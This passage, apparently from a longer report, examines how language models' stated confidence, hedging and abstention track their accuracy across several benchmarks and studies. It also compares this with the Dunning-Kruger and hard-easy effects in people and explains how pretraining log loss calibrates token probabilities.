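| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | +60 points | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 90% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Like Model C in the earlier example, the strongest model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. It is also calibrated only because of how hard this test happens to be. On a harder test where it got 60% right, the 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy would return.

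More generally, suppose that mean confidence changes by $r$ points for each point of accuracy gained. If accuracy rises by $\Delta a$, the gap changes by

$$\Delta\text{gap} = r\,\Delta a - \Delta a = -(1-r)\,\Delta a$$

The gap shrinks whenever $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is negative, stronger models are less confident, which is the reported pattern. If $r$ is zero, confidence is constant. If $r$ is between 0 and 1, stronger models are more confident, but their confidence rises less than their accuracy. Because the gap shrinks in all three cases, they can only be distinguished by looking at mean confidence.

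### Eleven small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) provides the clearest case of near-constant confidence. To study when a small model should pass a question to a person, Shen tested eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. The prompt asked for the letter of the answer and a whole-number confidence score.

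Shen first shuffled the answer options in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the correct answer was "A" in all 817 questions (including 200 set aside for calibration). A model that always chose "A" would have scored 100% before the shuffle, compared with 24.8% after it. Without the shuffle, a small model's tendency to choose "A" would have raised its accuracy score and hidden some of its overconfidence.

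In all 22 combinations of model and test, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%. Accuracy rose with size in every family. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy climbed towards a fixed level of confidence, "not because larger models hedge". The five Qwen2.5 models show this on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
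| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83.4% | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 97.9% | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92.2% | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94.1% | 0.655 |

Shen reports median confidence, but accuracy and ECE put limits on the mean. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE (the fourth column) and at least accuracy minus ECE. The 0.5B model's mean was therefore at most 83.4%, and the 14B model's was at least 89.5%. The largest model in the series was more confident on average than the smallest, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy was smaller only because it was right far more often.

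Discrimination improved along the series. The 0.5B model's AUROC was close to chance, while the 14B model's was clearly above chance but still low. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.477 for the 0.5B model to 0.629 for the 14B model.

However, larger or more accurate models did not always have better discrimination. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and Gemma3-1B answered 25.5%, but their AUROCs were about the same, at 0.509 and 0.516. Neither model's confidence helped to identify its mistakes on this test, although the 12B model was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.068 compared with 0.687 for the 1B model. Gemma3-12B had better discrimination on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.640.

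Shen also repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt. Median confidence stayed high, at 90% to 95%, while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. The AUROCs, which had ranged from 0.489 for Gemma3-1B to 0.629 for Qwen2.5-14B with the original prompt, now all fell between 0.54 and 0.58. The larger model therefore lost most of its advantage in distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

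All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and Shen ran compressed versions of them on a laptop. The results explain why the gap shrinks between very weak and moderately capable models, but they cannot show whether confidence starts to fall at larger sizes.

### Larger models

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024), an earlier study that included larger models, found much the same. It tested eleven models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT families on ten datasets, using 17 ways of asking for confidence. Models of every size were overconfident. In some of the families, confidence fell once the models passed a certain size, which gives the reported pattern some support. But Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in calibration to higher accuracy. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gave confidence scores almost unrelated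 to its accuracy, while models with at least 70 billion had an ECE of about 0.1.

The effect of the prompt also depended on model size. A detailed prompt that defined the score and gave five worked examples lowered the larger models' ECE to about 0.07. Such prompts made the confidence of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less reliable, and those models did best when simply asked for the probability that their answer was right. A study that gives every model the same detailed prompt may therefore exaggerate the difference between small and large models.

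The results that Tao and colleagues published for the Qwen3 series on MMLU-Pro allow the same calculation as Shen's:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 91.1% | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 89.8% | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 89.9% | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 90.7% | 0.712 |
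| Qwen3-14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 89.8% | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 92.5% | 0.689 |

Accuracy nearly triples from top to bottom, while the upper limit on mean confidence stays between 90% and 93%. A model's mean confidence equals that limit if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. This is likely for the smaller models because their gaps are so large, and their mean confidence was therefore probably about 90%. The smallest models' figures are the least certain because the researchers discarded replies in the wrong format, up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B.

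Even so, the Qwen3 models' AUROC rose from near chance to about 0.7 at 8 billion parameters and then levelled off, whereas the imaginary models that always say 90% would stay at chance. A model's average confidence can stay the same while its confidence on individual questions becomes more informative, because it can become more confident on some questions and less confident on others. Constant average confidence is therefore compatible with better self-knowledge but does not demonstrate it.

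Other families in the same study show how much the trend varies:

- From Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, but the upper limit on mean confidence hardly moved, from 92% to 90%.
- In Gemma 3, the limit was 95% to 96% for the three smaller models and 90% for the 27B model, so confidence may have dropped at the largest size.
- From GPT-4.1 nano to the full GPT-4.1, the limit rose from 88% to 97%, so the stronger model may well have been more confident.

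Models of similar accuracy also differed widely in how well their stated confidence tracked correctness. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all answered between 77% and 79% of the questions correctly, but their ECE ranged from 0.081 to 0.177 and their AUROC from 0.721 to 0.790.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect and regression to the mean

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, introduced what is now called the Dunning-Kruger effect through four studies using tests of humour, grammar and logic. Participants who scored in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that a lack of skill both leads people to wrong answers and leaves them unable to recognise that the answers are wrong.

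According to Fortune (2023), the lowest-scoring students estimated that they had beaten 62% of test-takers, and the highest-scoring students estimated 68%. When self-ratings are this similar, weak performers must overestimate themselves and strong ones must underestimate themselves. If everyone had guessed the 65th percentile, people in the bottom quarter would have been about 52 points too high on average and those in the top quarter about 22 points too low, even if both groups were equally able to judge their own performance.

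Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. When two measurements are loosely related, people with an extreme value on one tend to be less extreme on the other. A person's test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the lowest scorers include some unlucky people whose self-ratings look too high next to that one score. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes the resulting error as "double-dipping" because the researcher uses the same test score both to decide who is unskilled and to calculate how far they overestimated themselves. The study avoided this by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.57 for ratings relative to others, but this pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in performance. Differences in self-insight had a negligible effect or slightly weakened it.

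Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add the limits of the scale as a cause. Someone near the bottom has little room to guess too low and a lot of room to guess too high, so even random errors will push the average guess up. However, *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* notes that dozens of studies have replicated the basic finding, and that two of Kruger and Dunning's original studies and some later research are evidence that regression is not the whole explanation.

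Only part of this debate applies to language models. When a model answers more than a thousand questions, luck moves its accuracy by only a point or two, so it could not have produced the gaps of 50 points or more that Shen found. The flat ratings do appear in many models, whose stated confidence hardly changes as accuracy rises. The measures also differ, because people mostly estimated their rank among others (psychologists call overestimating it overplacement), while models estimate the chance that their own answer is right.

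If models had a dual burden, weaker ones would be wrong more often and also worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The rise in AUROC in the Qwen3 series fits this, but the flat AUROC of the Gemma 3 models on ARC does not. Human experts offer a partial parallel to Gemma. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than nonexperts, but their resolution, a measure of how well confidence sorts answers by accuracy, was about as low.

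### Hard questions and easy ones

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can also change when only the questions get harder. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described a hard-easy effect in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a simple explanation, drawing on work by Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu from 1994. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only through a noisy judgement of how hard the question is, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

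Their eleven models, which were overconfident by 9 points overall, show the effect across exams. Mean accuracy was 59% on the LSAT logic puzzles and 94% on the SAT reading questions. Averaging the published figures for each model gives a mean confidence of 84% on the puzzles and 82% on the reading questions. The models were slightly more confident on the puzzles, where they made far more mistakes, so they were overconfident by 25 points there and underconfident by 12 points on the reading questions.

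One model's gap can therefore differ greatly between studies. In Shen's study, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.043 on ARC-Challenge. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested the same model on MMLU-Pro, where it got 26% of the questions right and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.673. All five of the paper's main models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on that exam. The models were not as consistently overconfident on the easier tests.

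A scoring fault can look like extreme overconfidence, as probably happened with Kimi K2 in the study by Ghosh and Panday. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program read only the first character of each reply. When a prompt asked the models to reason before answering, replies began with words such as "Let" or "The", and average accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When a program searched the same replies for the final answer, average accuracy was 76%. Karmakar and Chatterjee also used first-character scoring on MMLU-Pro, so some of the gap there may have the same cause.

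LifeEval, Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy task, varies the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model's estimate has to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and American life tables give the real probability that it will. With a margin of 1 year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the real chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the chance of success rose by 82. This pattern of too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

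### Different confidence at the same accuracy

LifeEval also provides the best evidence of a real difference in confidence between models. Weak and strong models get similar scores on it, so a difference in the gap has to come mostly from confidence. Michael and colleagues compared five models that their makers market as reasoning models with six that they classed as chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
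|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence gap | −0.7 points | +13.7 points |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with real chance of success | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups' gaps differ by 14.4 points, 13 of which come from lower confidence. The fourth row shows the strength of the hard-easy effect. A value of 0 means the gap is the same at every difficulty because confidence falls along with the chance of success, while a value near 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, close to that of the imaginary model that always gives the same confidence. The reasoning models were less confident on average because they lowered their confidence when the margin was narrow.

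Some models may have calculated the probability from memorised life tables, which are public, instead of judging it. A check by Claude Sonnet 4 found strong evidence that the model had used values from the tables in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from OpenAI's o3. It found almost no such evidence in replies from the three Claude models, so these allow a cleaner comparison. Among replies with no sign of the tables, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 54.3% with a mean confidence of 52.7%, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 52.7% with a mean confidence of 79.7%. Memorised tables therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the groups.

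Reasoning may not explain it either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are in the reasoning group, but they got only 42% and 45% of the LSAT puzzles right, while the other three models in the group got at least 95%. The Claude models may therefore have answered without reasoning at length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the chat models, got 97% of the puzzles right, and its hard-easy value on LifeEval was 0.192, close to the average for the reasoning group. Most of the reasoning models were also newer than most of the chat models, so other differences in training could have made their confidence more responsive.

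The lower confidence on LifeEval did not extend to every test. Four models solved nearly all the LSAT puzzles, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% correct and 78% confidence. Confidence minus accuracy was −2 points for the first group and +41 for the second, because accuracy differed by much more than confidence did. In the formula above, $r$ was about 0.27.

Individual models varied too. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 96.5% of the puzzles right, but o3's mean confidence was 82% and Gemini's was 98%. Llama 3.1 8B got only 34% right with a confidence of 89%, so this weak model was more confident than o3 but less confident than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison uses only 86 questions, but o3 was also underconfident on the two science and reading tests and on true-or-false trivia, so it is probably this study's best example of a strong but underconfident model.

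A model's confidence ranking can also change from one task to another. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least confident of the eleven models on LifeEval but the most confident on HaluEval, at 96%. On HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers had supplied, only 52% of which were right.

### A study of programming questions

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the Dunning-Kruger effect in six models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. According to its abstract, the bias is stronger in less competent models and in rare languages. In the paper's charts, weak models such as Mistral 7B state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies, as one would expect if confidence changed little with accuracy. However, the statistics meant to support the paper's conclusion have serious errors.

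The researchers correlated overestimation with true performance twice, once across the 37 languages and once across the six models. Both analyses gave identical correlations (0.775, 0.640 and 0.592) and identical p-values. The smallest p-value was $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is plausible for 37 languages but impossible for a rank correlation across six models. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, so even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. The figures for models are probably a copy of those for languages. The same three correlations also appear for the untrained baseline in another experiment, which used only eight languages and a different dataset.

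The measure of overestimation is also unsuitable, because the researchers subtracted relative confidence from stated confidence when they should have subtracted accuracy. To get relative confidence, they repeatedly asked a model which of two questions it was surer about, converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players, and rescaled them from 0 to 1. The least certain question then gets 0 and the most certain gets 1, whether the model is right about nearly everything or nearly nothing. The average rating is therefore not an estimate of accuracy, so subtracting it from stated confidence doesn't measure overestimation.

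Even taken at face value, the correlations contradict the abstract. The Dunning–Kruger effect would require a negative correlation, but these are positive, and the accompanying text says that overestimation is higher for models and languages with higher performance. The discussion also allows that the effect may be purely statistical. The study therefore adds little to the case that weak models are worse at estimating their own performance.

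### A test that could separate the explanations

Testing whether stronger models judge their own answers better requires comparing models on questions that are equally difficult for each of them. Giving them the same exam doesn't achieve this, because a question that is hard for a small model may be trivial for a large one. Choosing exams on which both models get 60% right helps, but it isn't enough, because the mix of questions also affects AUROC.

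For example, suppose a model states 90% confidence on the easier half of a test and 70% on the harder half. If it gets 95% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half right, its accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.86. If it states the same confidences on a second test but gets 65% and 55% right, its accuracy is still 60% but its AUROC is 0.55. The model separates the easier half from the harder half perfectly on both tests, but its AUROC is lower on the second because the two halves differ less in difficulty.

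Researchers could handle this by having each model answer a large pool of questions several times and using its share of right answers to estimate how hard each question is for that model. They could then choose a set of questions for each model with the same spread of difficulty, and measure confidence and accuracy on new answers rather than the ones used to estimate difficulty. The sets should also cover similar subjects, since Tao and colleagues found that hedges had an AUROC more than 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in those such as law and history.

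On such questions, models that state a fixed level of confidence would have the same gap regardless of their strength. A stronger model with lower mean confidence but the same AUROC would be more cautious overall but no better at identifying its mistakes. A higher AUROC would show that it was better at identifying them, even if its mean confidence were unchanged.

LifeEval comes closest to this test because it holds accuracy nearly constant, and the newer models it tested were less confident and matched their confidence better to the real odds. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, since a margin of 1 year is harder to meet than a margin of 20. With a question about history or medicine, the difficulty usually isn't clear from the wording, so the model has to judge how much it knows about the subject.

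## How often current models hedge, abstain or guess

Chatbots hedge, refuse and guess in ordinary use, even when nobody asks how sure they are. A fair score for these responses gives credit to a hedged answer when it is right.

### Scoring a hedge by the way it leans

"It's probably Canberra" gives a specific answer, so a researcher can mark it right or wrong and use the hedge to set the confidence. If we assume "probably" means 70%, the right answer, Canberra, has a Brier score of $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, and "It's probably Sydney" scores $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. If we assume a plain statement means 95%, it scores 0.0025 when right and 0.9025 when wrong.

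For a model that always expresses confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time, the average Brier score is

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term is the cost of sounding more or less sure than the accuracy justifies.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score | Score if confidence matched accuracy | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 60% | 95% | 0.3625 | 0.24 | 0.1225 |
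| Cautious model | 90% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Hedging adds to the cautious model's Brier score, but only about a third as much as overconfidence adds to the bold model's, because the cautious model's confidence is 20 points from its accuracy and the bold model's is 35 points away. The score doesn't inherently favor caution, so if the cautious model gave its confidence as 55%, it would also be 35 points off and receive the same penalty of 0.1225.

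On a true-or-false claim, refusing to lean either way amounts to 50% confidence and scores 0.25. A 70% hedge averages $0.49 - 0.4a$, where $a$ is the share of hedges that lean the right way, so hedging scores better than refusing if $a$ is above 60%. Qazi and colleagues count hedges and refusals together, so we can't tell from their coverage figures whether the hedges were right that often. For open questions, "I don't know" has no natural confidence percentage, and researchers usually count it separately.

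### Unprompted hedges in five open models

*Wrong with Confidence* tested unprompted hedging in five models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Each model got 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without the main reference. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

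The sensible reply to the shortened question is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. They answered 98.3% of the full questions. The published percentages correspond to these counts for both versions together:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
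| Unhedged answers | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so the hedges carried some information. On the full questions alone, 64% of hedged answers and 35% of unhedged ones were wrong, so the shortened questions do not explain the difference.

The models' hedged answers were right only 36% of the time, the reverse of "hedged but correct". Few readers would take "I think" to mean 36%, so even the hedges probably sounded too sure. If a reader takes a plain statement as 95% sure, the unhedged answers, which were right 59.8% of the time, almost exactly match the bold model in the example above.

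The hedges were also too rare to be much use as a warning. Ignoring every hedged answer would have cut the error rate only from 44% to 40% and discarded 72 right answers. That is roughly what the study's AUROC of 0.56 means in practice.

The models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when questions had been shortened to leave out information (27.3%) than when they were given in full (22.3%), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing the model had assumed.

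The five models had similar error rates on the full questions, from 34.5% to 41.7%, so the study cannot show much about the effect of capability. The most relevant comparison is between Google's Gemma 3 27B, which hedged 19% of its wrong answers, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, which hedged 39%. Their error rates on the full questions differed little, at 41.7% and 38.6%. Gemma 4 may simply hedge more often whether it is right or wrong, but readers can't check this because the published table does not give each model's hedges on right answers.

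The study defined hedging narrowly. Its raters used three levels and put "likely" and "generally" in the middle one, along with plain statements. The 75.3% of wrong answers it counted as unhedged therefore include some with a mild qualification. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

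The researchers preregistered their plan and list nine departures from it. The largest concerns 247 replies that only asked for clarification or refused. The raters had marked most of these as wrong answers, and the researchers relabelled them as abstentions after an AI-assisted review. The change seems right, because a reply such as "I'm not sure which team you mean" is not a wrong answer. Counting such replies as hedged errors would also have made hedges look like a better warning of error than they were.

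Two other departures affect the evidence on hedging. The raters first agreed only moderately on how to label the wording (a kappa of 0.498), then reread the definitions, labelled it again and agreed completely. The final labels are consistent, but ordinary readers might label the wording differently. The researchers also dropped a plan to ask each question repeatedly, which could have shown whether the models had any uncertainty to express when they gave wrong answers without hedging.

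Models can also overstate an answer by omitting where it applies. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that several models gave a single answer as if it applied across the UK when the rules differ between the four nations. Those answers needed a limit such as "in England" rather than a hedge such as "probably", so a study that counts only expressions of doubt would miss the omission.

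### Guessing among the strongest models

None of the five models in *Wrong with Confidence* is among the strongest of late 2026. For the strongest, the most useful public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and was meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models had no search or other tools, and were told in the prompt to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than a wrong answer.

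A grading model puts each reply into one of four groups: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the right figure is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply is "not attempted" only if it gives no answer, such as one that just admits to not knowing the figure, so "probably 24.8" should count as correct and "probably 28.0" as incorrect. The results therefore show how often models guess, but not how sure the guesses sounded.

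A "hallucination" is usually a false statement that a model presents as fact. The test's hallucination rate has a more specific meaning:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The rate is 100% for a model that answers every question and never gives a partial answer, regardless of its accuracy, and 0% for a model that declines whenever it would have been wrong.

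Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These are all strong models, and greater capability evidently does not determine how readily a model guesses. Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on the company's general index in November, yet their hallucination rates differ by 39 points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above both on the index and guessed more than either. It was also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test and on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam.

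The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right. If it got at least 65% of all questions right, as its ranking suggests, it gave wrong answers to at most about 21 questions in 100.

### What the guesses gain and cost

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With accuracy $A$, hallucination rate $H$ and net score $N$ all written as fractions,

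$$N = A - H(1-A)$$

so any two of the figures give the third. For Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of $(0.48+0.50)/1.50$, or about 65%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, which imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, with selective accuracy calculated from the right and wrong answers alone.

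| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 46 | 76% |

In this small group, the more accurate models also guessed more. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers and guessed the most, while Argon gave the fewest right answers and hardly any wrong ones. Their net scores are equal. Argon is the more careful model, as its higher rate of declining to answer suggests, but that rate is not evidence that it has more knowledge.

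Whether the extra guesses are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers per 100 questions and about 13 more wrong ones. Opus would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did at most a little over half as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but is unlikely to be true for someone looking up a drug dose.

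Part of the difference between models could arise because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If a later version correctly answers 10 of the questions the first one declined, its rate rises to 67%, although it still gets only 20 wrong. This may explain some of the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 50% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. It cannot explain the large gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon, because Opus gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

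The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the previous version of the test. A month later, Argon's rate on version 1.1 was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only changed from 51% to 50% between versions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors. Rates are therefore comparable only within one version.

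Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed to 2%. The model's rate on AA-Omniscience was about 50%. Comparing OpenAI's 2% with Argon's 4% is therefore misleading, because GPT-6 Astra guessed far more than Argon on the same test.

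A low hallucination rate counts for 5% of the general index, so the index is not a fully independent measure of capability either. Carbon's 39-point advantage over Opus 5.5 on hallucination rate was worth about 2 points on the index, and Carbon ranked first by one point. Using the index to test whether stronger models guess less would therefore be partly circular.

### Less guessing without more knowledge

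Guessing fell sharply between two earlier Gemini models while accuracy barely changed. Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the successor's hallucination rate was 38 points lower. Per 100 questions, the successor therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer.

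If the two models knew roughly the same facts, nearly all the answers the newer one withheld would have been wrong. That would mean it could tell many of its likely errors from its likely successes, rather than just having a higher threshold for answering. Alternatively, the newer model may have known more but also withheld some right answers, so that the gain and the loss cancelled out.

Argon may also have declined questions it would have answered correctly. On the previous version of AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was 50%, 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, although it scored 23 points higher on the general index. It may have known fewer of these facts, since the index covers much besides factual recall, but a model that declines half the questions could well be withholding some correct answers. One way to find out would be to ask Argon the same questions again, instruct it to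 always answer, and count how many of the previously declined ones it gets right.

### Weak models that refuse and weak models that guess

In their 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found no rule that weaker models guess more, contrary to what the reported pattern would suggest. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, declined to answer far more often than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right and had a rate of 81%.

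Haiku's caution did not make its answers more reliable than GPT-5's, however. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave about 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave about 39 right and 49 wrong. Haiku answered less than half as often, but a little over 40% of each model's answers were right.

An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model can only reach a rate that low by declining almost every question it cannot answer, and the simplest way to do that is to decline nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their net score has the same weakness, since a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

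Other small models hardly ever decline to answer. In *Second Guess*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. When they added "I don't know" to the four options, the average share of wrong answers fell only from 40% to 38%. In several combinations of model and test, the model never chose the new option.

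They often changed their answers, though. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B moved from a wrong option to "I don't know" on 2 questions and from a wrong option to another option on 21. Aravindan and Kejriwal therefore treated any change of answer as an abstention. That cut the share of wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but it also withheld right answers on about 9% of questions. A changed answer was thus a usable sign of uncertainty that the models' replies did not express. The tests did not let the models reason in writing before answering, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

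Some older evidence also suggests that stronger models abstain less often. In *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that in the families they studied, larger models and those with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. But Qazi and colleagues found that the larger versions of some models from about the same period gave fewer verdicts.

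Training a model to reason at length also doesn't reliably teach it when to decline. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues built a test called AbstentionBench and found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. These questions require a model to notice a fault in the question, whereas the obscure facts in AA-Omniscience require it to recognise a gap in its own knowledge. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience does not show that a model would ask which chief the user meant.

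The small models that Aravindan and Kejriwal tested rarely chose "I don't know", while GPT-4o often declined to answer in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. Size alone does not explain the difference. Llama 3.1 70B is many times larger than any of the small models, yet it hardly ever declined in the Kumaran study, even though the prompt encouraged caution.

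## Why training makes a model sound sure or hesitant

Models of similar strength can differ greatly in how often they hedge or decline to answer, because what a model knows and how it expresses confidence come partly from different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet an assistant. Post-training teaches it to answer people. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

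### How pretraining calibrates token probabilities

During pretraining, every prediction gets a penalty called log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is high for false certainty. Suppose a model prefers one of two possible continuations and is right 60% of the time. If it gives its preferred continuation a probability of $c$, its average loss is

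$$-0.6\ln c - 0.4\ln(1-c)$$

The loss is 0.98 when $c$ is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 when $c$ is 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches how often it is right.

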